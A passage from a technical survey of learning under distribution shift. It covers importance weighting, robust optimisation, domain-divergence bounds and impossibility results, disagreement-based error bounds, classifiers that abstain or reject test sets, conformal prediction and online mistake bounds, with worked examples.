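Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% on the component requires an overall error rate of at most 0.05%. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 test examples from P with no errors. About 30 of them would come from the component, and 29 error-free examples drawn directly from the component would give the same guarantee. A broad mixture makes B finite, but the guarantee for each part still depends on how much evidence there is about that part. A broad mixture may also lead the learner to a model that works for the same reasons on all the components, but the bound does not capture this benefit.

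### Importance weighting

If the density ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z) is known, we can correct for the shift by importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by its density ratio. As shown above, R_Q(h) equals the average of w(z) × ℓ(h, z) under P, so the average weighted loss over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q. Under covariate shift the ratio depends only on the input, so unlabelled examples from Q are enough to estimate it. Under label shift the ratio is each class's frequency under Q divided by its frequency under P.

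Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. Suppose that 2% of the developer's photographs were taken indoors, and that the customers take the same kind of indoor photographs but no outdoor ones. Each indoor photograph has a weight of 50 and each outdoor one a weight of 0, so a sample of 10,000 of the developer's photographs contains only about 200 with nonzero weight.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how the loss of precision depends on the weights. Under P, the weights always have a mean of 1. If D is the mean of their squares, their variance is D − 1. For one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights of at most B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

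R_Q(h) ≤ weighted error on the sample + 2B ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √[2D ln(1/δ) / n]

In the example, B and D are both 50, so the margin for 10,000 photographs at 95% confidence is 0.18. The test-set bound without distribution shift had a margin of 0.012.

The weights can also be unbounded. Suppose the training and test inputs both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in testing. A training input at 0 has a weight of 0.1, and one at 4 has a weight of about 275. Only about 6 in 100,000 training inputs lie at least 4 from 0, compared with 69% of test inputs, so a few extreme points can determine which model the learner selects. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that D is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test one. In a two-dimensional experiment, importance weighting worked well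 when the ratio of training to test standard deviation was 0.75. When the ratio was 0.3, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points.

Importance weighting can also make a model worse if its assumption about the labels is false. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with threshold classifiers, which predict 1 for inputs below some threshold t and 0 for the rest. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold on these data is 0.7, with an error rate of 10%.

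Now suppose that all test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Importance weighting gives training inputs in this range a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0, so the learner moves the threshold to 1. This reduces the test error from 100% to 0% if the test labels are 1, like the training labels in this range, but increases it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. The labelled training data and the unlabelled test data are the same in both cases, so only the covariate shift assumption, which is false in the second case, implies that weighting will help.

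### Importance weighting in deep networks

Importance weighting changes a fitted model by changing which errors matter most. When a deep network can fit every training example, there is no need to trade one error against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still have an effect in that case. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data.

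By then, networks trained with different importance weights agreed on test images about as often as networks with different random seeds did (82% against 78%, although the 82% came from majority votes over nine seeds). Penalising large network weights, a method called L2 regularisation, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the strength of the correction for distribution shift now depends on a regularisation setting that has no obvious connection with Q. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a replication with consistent results.

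Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest training points. That boundary does not depend on how the examples are weighted. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and that extra copies of a point do not move the boundary.

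Wang and colleagues argue that the cause is the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a correctly classified example falls roughly as e^(−m), where m is its margin. Weighting an example by 256 then has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As training continues, the margins grow without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 stops mattering. If the loss falls as 1/m instead, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margins become.

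They proposed losses of this second type, which improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy in experiments with neural networks. In their theoretical analysis of label shift, the weights that worked were roughly the cube of the density ratio. With these weights, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q, which was the original reason for weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes other remedies, including methods that learn the weights during training.

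All of these findings concern training. A developer can still use importance weights to evaluate a finished network on held-out examples from P, because the estimate is unbiased for any fixed model. The only difficulties are its variance and the need to know the ratio.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Importance weighting requires a particular Q. Distributionally robust optimisation instead guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of P. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define its objective as the worst-case risk

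max R_Q(h), over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

where D is some measure of divergence and r is the radius that the developer chooses. The learner looks for the model that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the true test distribution is within the radius, the worst-case risk is an upper limit on the test risk. The definition also requires Q to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under P, so it offers no protection outside the support of P.

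Suppose the set contains every distribution whose density ratio to P is at most B. The worst distribution in the set puts as much probability as it can on the examples with the highest loss, so the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst 1/B of P. For the zero-one loss, this is B × R_P(h), up to a maximum of 1. A model with 1% error under P has a worst-case error of 20% when B is 20. Unless that maximum is reached, the model with the smallest ordinary error also has the smallest worst-case error. These can be different models when the loss takes more than two values, as cross-entropy does.

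A developer who knows which groups might become more common can use a smaller set. Group DRO, a popular version of the method, tries to minimise the risk on the worst of several known groups, such as indoor and outdoor photographs. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

Robust optimisation on a finite sample also reweights the training examples, so it has the same problem as importance weighting in networks that fit all their data. Zhai and colleagues prove this for the squared loss. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly. Any weighting scheme that reaches zero training error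 therefore ends at the same model as ordinary training from the same starting point.

They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters on these images. They also extended the result to very wide neural networks and to classification. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

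### A distance that depends on the hypothesis class

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues avoid both of their objections to total variation by considering only events on which two models from the hypothesis class disagree. Write R_P(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ give different labels to an input from P, and R_Q(h, h′) for the same probability under Q. The HΔH-divergence (pronounced "H delta H") is

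d(P, Q) = 2 × max over h and h′ in the class of |R_P(h, h′) − R_Q(h, h′)|

It ranges from 0 to 2. The bound also uses the joint error λ, the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any one function in the class achieves. Call that function h\*. For every h in the class, under the zero-one loss with two labels,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + R_Q(h, h\*)

≤ R_Q(h\*) + R_P(h, h\*) + ½ d(P, Q)

≤ R_Q(h\*) + R_P(h) + R_P(h\*) + ½ d(P, Q)

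= R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first line holds because h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The second line uses the definition of the divergence to replace disagreement under Q with disagreement under P. The third line holds because two functions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Labelled examples from P are enough to estimate R_P(h). Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled examples, because whether two models disagree on an input does not depend on the correct label. The estimate comes from searching for the pair of models whose disagreements best predict which distribution each input came from. If the class has VC dimension 10 and there are 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound adds about 0.20 to allow for error in this estimate. For large neural networks, this allowance is far larger, and finding the best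 pair is computationally intractable.

Unlabelled data cannot determine λ, because λ includes errors under Q. The two labelling rules described earlier agree on outdoor photographs, but one swaps "cat" and "dog" indoors. If the hypothesis class contains only the normal rule, λ is 0 when that rule is true and 1 when the swapped rule is true, even though the unlabelled photographs are the same. If the class contains both rules, λ is 0 in either case. But because the two rules disagree on every indoor photograph and no outdoor one, half the divergence is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. A richer class can reduce λ, but it may also increase the divergence.

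Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, tested an approximation to a bound of this kind on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. They assumed λ was small enough to ignore and replaced the divergence with a measure of how well a linear classifier could tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. On a scale from 0 to 1, reviews of kitchen appliances were 0.34 from reviews of clothing, and reviews of books were 0.78 away. As the approximation predicted, classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing. The approximation's values were too large to serve as guarantees, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

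They also considered a developer who has some labelled clothing reviews to combine with the others. Under their approximation, once there were more than 3,130 clothing reviews, the best choice was to ignore DVD reviews, even if the supply was infinite. The exact figure depends on a constant they chose, but the reason is general. More DVD reviews reduce the sampling gap for DVDs without making DVD reviews any more similar to clothing reviews.

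### Interleaved points

Nobody can estimate the joint error λ without labels from Q. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace λ.

Their counterexample again uses threshold classifiers, which predict 1 below the threshold and 0 from the threshold on. With six points in each distribution, it looks like this:

| | Inputs, all equally likely | Correct label |
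|---|---|---|
| Training distribution P | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 0 |
| Test distribution Q | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 |

The covariate shift assumption holds, because the rule "odd numbers are 0 and even numbers are 1" is correct under both distributions. Two threshold classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The points alternate, so any interval contains at most one more point from one distribution than from the other, and R_P(h, h′) and R_Q(h, h′) differ by at most 1/6. The divergence is therefore 1/3.

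To find λ, place the threshold between 0 and 1. The classifier is then right about every training point and wrong about five of the six test points, for a total error of 5/6. Moving the threshold past the next pair of points corrects one test error but adds one training error, and no other position does better, so λ is 5/6. For a classifier with no training error, the bound is

R_Q(h) ≤ 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1

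A classifier with its threshold at 0 attains this bound. It predicts 0 everywhere, which is right for every training point and wrong for every test point.

With n points in each distribution, the divergence is 2/n and λ is 1 − 1/n. As n grows, threshold classifiers become unable to tell the input distributions apart, but the bound stays at 1 and the same classifier still attains it. The total variation distance is also 1 for every n, because P and Q share no points.

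A learner that used functions other than thresholds would have the same problem. The test labels could be all 1 or all 0 without violating covariate shift. As with the two labelling rules for indoor photographs, the learner gets the same data either way, and its error rates in the two cases sum to 1. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use this to prove that a small divergence and covariate shift are not sufficient for a low test error. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule gives a test error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

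A second theorem shows that a small λ and covariate shift are not sufficient either. A modified version of the earlier example illustrates this. The training labels are still 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1, but alternating points replace the evenly spread inputs between 0.9 and 1. The training inputs use the odd points and the test inputs use the even ones. The test labels can again be all 1 or all 0. In the first case a threshold of 1 has a joint error of 0.2, and in the second a threshold of 0.7 has a joint error of 0.1. Narrowing the intervals makes both errors as small as desired. But the learner cannot tell which threshold is right, and half the divergence is about 0.9.

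If the divergence and λ are both small, the bound guarantees a low test error for any model with a low error under P, without assuming covariate shift. The theorems apply to learners that must label every input, so they do not rule out guarantees for learners that may abstain.

Labels that alternate from one point to the next are unrealistic, and assuming that nearby inputs usually have the same label would exclude the counterexample. But covariate shift alone does not require this. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues observe that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, so assuming covariate shift gives the learner almost no information.

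### Other losses

The HΔH-divergence applies to the zero-one loss. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalise it to other losses, including those for predicting numbers. Write L_P(h, h′) for the average loss under P when h′ supplies the correct answers, and L_Q(h, h′) for the same under Q. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = max over h and h′ in the class of |L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′)|

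which equals half the HΔH-divergence for the zero-one loss. If h_P is the best function in the class under P and h_Q the best under Q, and the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + L_P(h, h_P) + disc(P, Q) + L_P(h_P, h_Q)

The bound of Mansour and colleagues can be much tighter than that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues when no function in the class is very accurate. Suppose one function is the best under both distributions and has a 10% error rate on each. For that function, the Mansour bound is 10% plus the discrepancy. The Ben-David bound is 30% plus the discrepancy, because λ adds the function's error rates under both distributions, another 20%. In the example with interleaved points, however, both bounds equal 1. The Mansour bound also still contains terms that depend on h_Q, which nobody can identify without labels from Q.

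### Making the distributions match

Many domain adaptation methods are designed to reduce the divergence by changing the network's representation of its inputs. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network learns to predict the labels of the training examples, while another learns to predict from the representation whether an input came from P or Q. Training adjusts the representation to make the first task easy and the second hard. If it succeeds, both R_P(h) and the divergence are small.

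Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that the test error can still be as high as 100%. In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and test inputs between 1 and 2:

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Test inputs | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 |

A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0. But below 0.5 the training label is now 0 and the test label is 1, and above 0.5 the labels are swapped. Every classifier that uses this representation therefore misclassifies each point under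 exactly one of the distributions. Its two error rates sum to 1, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

The developer would see a perfect match and no training errors, but could not detect the increase in λ without labels from Q. The bound gave no guarantee on the original inputs either, because half the divergence was 1. However, the new representation rules out a classifier that works on both distributions, which was possible with the original inputs.

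Matching also causes errors whenever the classes have different frequencies under P and Q. Suppose 80% of the developer's photographs show dogs but only 40% of the customers' do. If the representation has the same distribution under P and Q, any classifier that uses it must predict "dog" for the same share s of photographs in both. The error rate is at least |s − 0.8| under P and at least |s − 0.4| under Q, so the two rates sum to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on this sum that also covers imperfect matches. If the training error is low, a better match then means a higher test error. Their results do not apply to methods that look for features whose relation to the label is the same in several environments, since those methods use labels from each environment.

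### Bounds from disagreement

The HΔH-divergence considers every pair of models in the class, but a developer usually wants a guarantee for one finished model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the model h fixed and vary only a second function h′, which they call the critic. They define the disagreement discrepancy as

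Δ(h, h′) = R_Q(h, h′) − R_P(h, h′)

If h′ is the true labelling rule, Δ(h, h′) is exactly the shift gap. The true rule is unknown under Q, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to agree with h on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. They then assume that the true rule gives no larger a discrepancy than this critic does. With n held-out labelled examples from P and m unlabelled ones from Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

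R_Q(h) ≤ error of h on the sample from P + measured discrepancy of the critic + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

The assumption replaces λ, and its strength depends on the choice of critics. If a critic could swap the labels of all indoor photographs while leaving the outdoor ones alone, the bound would be vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits (the scores it gives to each class). They reason that if no simple rule agrees with the model on P and contradicts it on Q, the true rule probably does not either. They acknowledge that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The theorem therefore restates the problem in a form that may be easier to judge, and the evidence for the assumption comes from experiments.

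They tested it on 11 image datasets with various kinds of shift, setting δ to 1%. The table compares it with two methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence and are not presented as upper bounds on the error. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate, and average thresholded confidence counts the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold.

| Method | True error no higher than predicted | Average distance from true error | True error no higher than predicted, after domain-adversarial training |
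|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75.0% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 18.3% |
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points | 1.7% |

The critics gave much more reliable but much looser bounds. The bounds were loose partly because some shifts had only 68 test images, which makes the square-root term alone at least 0.18.

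Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker result after domain-adversarial training. This training makes inputs from P and Q hard to tell apart, but a critic that agrees with h on P and not on Q could be used to distinguish them. Training therefore removes the critics that the bound relies on, without necessarily reducing the true error.

The bound also depends on finding a critic with a large discrepancy, since a poorly trained critic makes the model look safer than it is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic. Disagreement is binary, so gradient descent needs a smooth loss in its place. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the model's chosen class with the average of its scores for the other classes, but the critic disagrees whenever any one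 of those other scores is higher. With more than two classes, a critic can minimise this loss perfectly and still not reach the largest possible discrepancy, even with unlimited data.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on the probability the critic gives to the model's chosen class, and prove that it lacks this flaw. Their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models, and the resulting bounds were more reliable. With either loss, however, the true error exceeded the bound more often than δ allows when δ was small.

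## Guarantees for learners that can abstain, test for shift or keep learning

The impossibility results above concern a learner that must label every input and gets no more labels after training. Relaxing either condition makes guarantees possible even when Q has nothing in common with P. A learner that may refuse to answer can limit its errors on arbitrary test data, and a learner that sees the correct label after each prediction can limit its total mistakes.

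### Refusing individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a setting called PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled test inputs. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to use it, and refuses to answer on the rest. The true labelling rule must belong to the hypothesis class and must not change between training and testing, but the test inputs can be anything, including inputs that an adversary chose after studying h. The guarantee limits two rates:

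- the error rate on the test inputs, counting wrong answers but not refusals
- the refusal rate on fresh inputs from P

No learner can be guaranteed to refuse few of the test inputs, because sometimes it has no basis for answering any of them. The limit on refusals under P rules out a learner that never answers.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a function h from the class that makes no errors on the training examples.
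2. Find another function c in the class that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the class contains the normal rule for telling cats from dogs and a rule that swaps the labels indoors. The two rules agree on all the developer's outdoor photographs and disagree on all the customers' indoor ones, so Rejectron abstains on every indoor photograph. If the class contained only the normal rule, Rejectron would label them all.

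The limit on errors holds because the true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. It agrees with h on every training example, since h makes no errors there. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, Rejectron could choose the true rule as c and would not stop. This argument needs no assumption about where the test inputs come from.

The limit on refusals does need a shared distribution. Rejectron never refuses a training example, because every c agrees with h on all of them. A second sample from P has the same distribution as the training sample, so an argument like the one for VC dimension shows that Rejectron seldom refuses its members either. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, which limits how complicated the refused region can become. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ,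 both rates are at most

ε = √[2d log₂(2n) / n] + log₂(1/δ) / n

With d = 10 and 100,000 examples of each kind, both limits are 5.9% at 95% confidence, and with a million of each they are 2.0%. Without distribution shift, if a learner's class contains the true rule, its error falls roughly as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes.

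The refusal rate under Q is at most the refusal rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the customers take 5% of their photographs indoors and the rest come from P, the learner refuses at most about 11% of their photographs in this example. If the customers take all their photographs indoors, the distance is 1 and the learner may refuse every photograph.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on handwritten letters. The training images showed eight lower-case letters. Half of each test set came from the same source, and the other half was either capital letters or adversarial images. For the adversarial images, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies with imperceptible changes. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that decides what to refuse without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on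 the set with capitals but misclassified all the adversarial images. The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images and refused those that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it refused few images from the training distribution and made few errors on the images it classified in either test set.

The guarantee weakens quickly if no function in the class is perfect. Suppose some function has an error rate of at most η under both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate under Q and the refusal rate under P are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

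### The cost of computing what to refuse

Step 2 of Rejectron finds c by solving a learning problem. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it, and each remaining test input with the opposite label from h. It then chooses c to be the function with the fewest errors on this dataset. Usually no function in the class fits these labels exactly, and finding the best imperfect fit is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

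Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that an easier task, "reliable" learning, is enough. A reliable learner makes almost no false positives and, subject to that, as few false negatives as possible. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier on P and then treats the inputs it labels 0 and those it labels 1 separately. For the first group, it trains a reliable learner on a mixture of training examples with their true labels and test inputs all labelled 1. This learner predicts 1 only in regions with hardly any training examples labelled 0, so the algorithm can refuse those regions while refusing few inputs from P. The true rule makes no false positives on the mixture, so as long as the original classifier wrongly labels many test inputs 0, the learner can find another region to refuse.

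Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can be turned into a reliable learner. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and both are probably harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "bits 2 and 5 are both 1", are easy to learn when P and Q are the same. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which are conjunctions joined by "or", and whether such a learner exists has been an open question since 1984.

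Assumptions about P reduce the running time. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) gave the first polynomial-time PQ learners for linear classifiers. For a fixed accuracy, their running time is polynomial in the input dimension. They assume that the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution or a uniform distribution over bit strings, and assume nothing about the test inputs. Their algorithm looks for low-degree polynomials whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under P, and refuses inputs where such a polynomial is large.

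*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the labels that the trained classifier assigns. For DNF formulas with s terms on d uniformly random bits, this reduces the running time from about d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors. The paper gives a more precise error limit for imperfect classes. If the learner may refuse up to 10% of inputs from P, and the best function for P and Q together has 1% error on each and is also the best for P, the error limit under Q is 1% + (1% + 1%)/10% = 21%, plus a small ε.

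### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the test set as a whole. The learner again has labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. With high probability it must meet two conditions:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts the test set, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε under Q.
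- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates, such as the average of x₁ or of x₁x₂². The learner rejects the test set if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction.

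This works for classes in which every function lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the moments of P and Q match, the two polynomials are also close under Q, and the fitted polynomial is close to them. The test can need far fewer samples than checking whether P and Q are equal, which generally takes a number exponential in the dimension. It still takes a lot of computation, since a distribution over inputs with 100 coordinates has about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

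The test uses only inputs, so it cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. If customers send the same kinds of photographs but expect "cat" where the developer's annotators wrote "dog", completeness requires the learner to accept. When the labels do not fit the class perfectly, the guaranteed error is therefore a multiple of the joint error λ plus ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. They also found classes for which testing is much slower than ordinary learning. For convex regions in d dimensions with Gaussian inputs, known algorithms for ordinary learning take roughly 2^√d time, while any learner with this guarantee needs time exponential in d.

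Completeness does not guarantee acceptance after a small change in distribution, and the moment test can reject a test set even when the total variation distance is far below ε. Goel and colleagues designed tests that still accept when the distance is about ε. The total variation bound already guarantees a small shift gap in that case, but a developer would not know the distance. The tests provide a certificate without requiring the distance, and may also accept some test sets that are much further away.

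*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and low-degree polynomials of those inputs rarely take extreme values. For deeper networks, the running time grows much faster as the permitted error shrinks. The test inputs can be arbitrary, but the test labels must not be too extreme.

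In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that when P can be arbitrary, learning with the option to reject a whole test set is as hard as learning with the option to refuse individual inputs, even though the first seems much cruder. A testing learner rejects only when it has found a difference between the training and test inputs, and their method uses these differences to divide the input space into regions. In some regions the testing learner accepts, so its classifier is accurate. Other regions contain almost only test inputs, which the new learner refuses, or almost only training inputs, where errors hardly matter under Q. The equivalence implies that testing is also as hard as learning DNF formulas, even for linear classifiers, unless one assumes something about P. They avoided this hardness for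 linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

For noisy labels, the usual guarantee has been an error of at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error under P that any function in the class achieves. If opt is 10% and there is no shift at all, λ is 20%, so the guarantee permits an error of 30%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the term opt. Writing R_Q(h, f) for the rate of disagreement between h and f under Q, as before, the shift multiaccuracy error of h is

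SMAE(h) = max over f in the class of [R_Q(h, f) − R_P(f)]

If h\* is the function that achieves the joint error λ, then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h, h\*) + R_Q(h\*)

= [R_Q(h, h\*) − R_P(h\*)] + R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*)

≤ SMAE(h) + λ

Labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q are enough to estimate SMAE(h), so a learner can try to minimise it directly. In the example without shift, a learner that brings it down to ε is guaranteed an error of at most 20% + ε instead of 30% + ε. Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples needed to learn and test in this sense depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. The error bound still includes the joint error λ.

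### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets a model return a set of labels instead of one. In the cat-and-dog example, returning both labels amounts to abstaining. Suppose the developer holds out 999 labelled photographs and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. For a new photograph, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the 900th smallest of the 999.

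If the new photograph comes from P, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of all the scores, ignoring ties. It is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, so the set contains the correct label with that probability. This holds even for an inaccurate model, but such a model will often have to return both labels. If the new photograph comes from Q, the 1,000 places are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails.

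*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each score by its density ratio. Suppose that 20 of the 999 photographs are indoor ones, and that customers take only indoor photographs of the same kind. The outdoor photographs then have weight zero, and the 20 indoor ones and the new photograph have equal weights. The threshold must cover 90% of the total weight, so it is the 19th smallest of the 20 indoor scores. If there were only eight indoor photographs, they would have about 89% of the weight between them. This is less than 90%, so the method would have to return both labels every time.

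This guarantee covers a single prediction set, which has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label over the random draw of both the held-out photographs and the new one. That chance may be lower for a particular kind of photograph, such as black cats in dim rooms. The method assumes that the shift is covariate shift, that the density ratio is known and that the support of Q lies within that of P.

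Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all three requirements, but the learner must see the correct label after each prediction. Let α be the target rate of misses, meaning sets that omit the correct label, and let α_t be the rate that the method aims for at step t. After each step it sets

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger. If α_t falls below 0 the method returns all labels, so it cannot miss, and if α_t rises above 1 it returns none, so it must miss. This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

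γ × (αT − number of misses) = α_(T+1) − α₁

and so the number of misses differs from αT by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ.

With α and α₁ at 10% and γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 91, so 10,000 predictions include between 909 and 1,091 misses, whatever the sequence of inputs and labels. The guarantee covers the long-run average, not any one prediction, and the misses may cluster just after a change. A method that returned every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also satisfy it, so the guarantee alone does not show that the sets are informative.

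### Learning from every label

A learner that always gives a single answer can also limit its mistakes if it sees the correct label after each prediction. Suppose the hypothesis class contains N functions, one of which is the true rule. The halving algorithm starts with all N. For each input, it predicts the label that most of the remaining functions give, then sees the correct label and removes the functions that were wrong.

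Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the functions on the list were wrong, so the list shrinks to at most half its length. After M mistakes it contains at most N/2^M functions. The true rule always stays on the list, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

M ≤ log₂ N

The proof uses no probability, so the inputs can come from P and then Q, or from an adversary. If the class contains only the normal rule and the rule that swaps the labels indoors, the learner makes at most one mistake, because the first indoor photograph whose label it sees shows which rule is true.

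The bound requires a finite class or a similar restriction. Suppose the class contains every threshold on a line. An adversary can choose each input between the largest input known to have label 1 and the smallest known to have label 0, then reveal the label that the learner did not predict. The learner is wrong every time, even though some threshold fits all the labels. Rejectron has a guarantee for this class because the class has VC dimension 1. Unlike this learner, Rejectron can abstain and sees all the test inputs before it answers.

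If no function in the class is always right, the halving algorithm may remove them all. The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of each function that was wrong instead of removing it, and to choose a label at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable reduction, for any sequence of T inputs and labels fixed in advance,

expected mistakes ≤ mistakes of the best single function + √[(T ln N) / 2]

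Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single function makes. For 1,000 functions and 10,000 inputs, the expected regret is at most 186. However, the best function may itself be poor. If half the inputs come from P and half from Q, its error rate over a long sequence is about λ/2, so this guarantee is also weak when the joint error λ is large.

### Solomonoff induction

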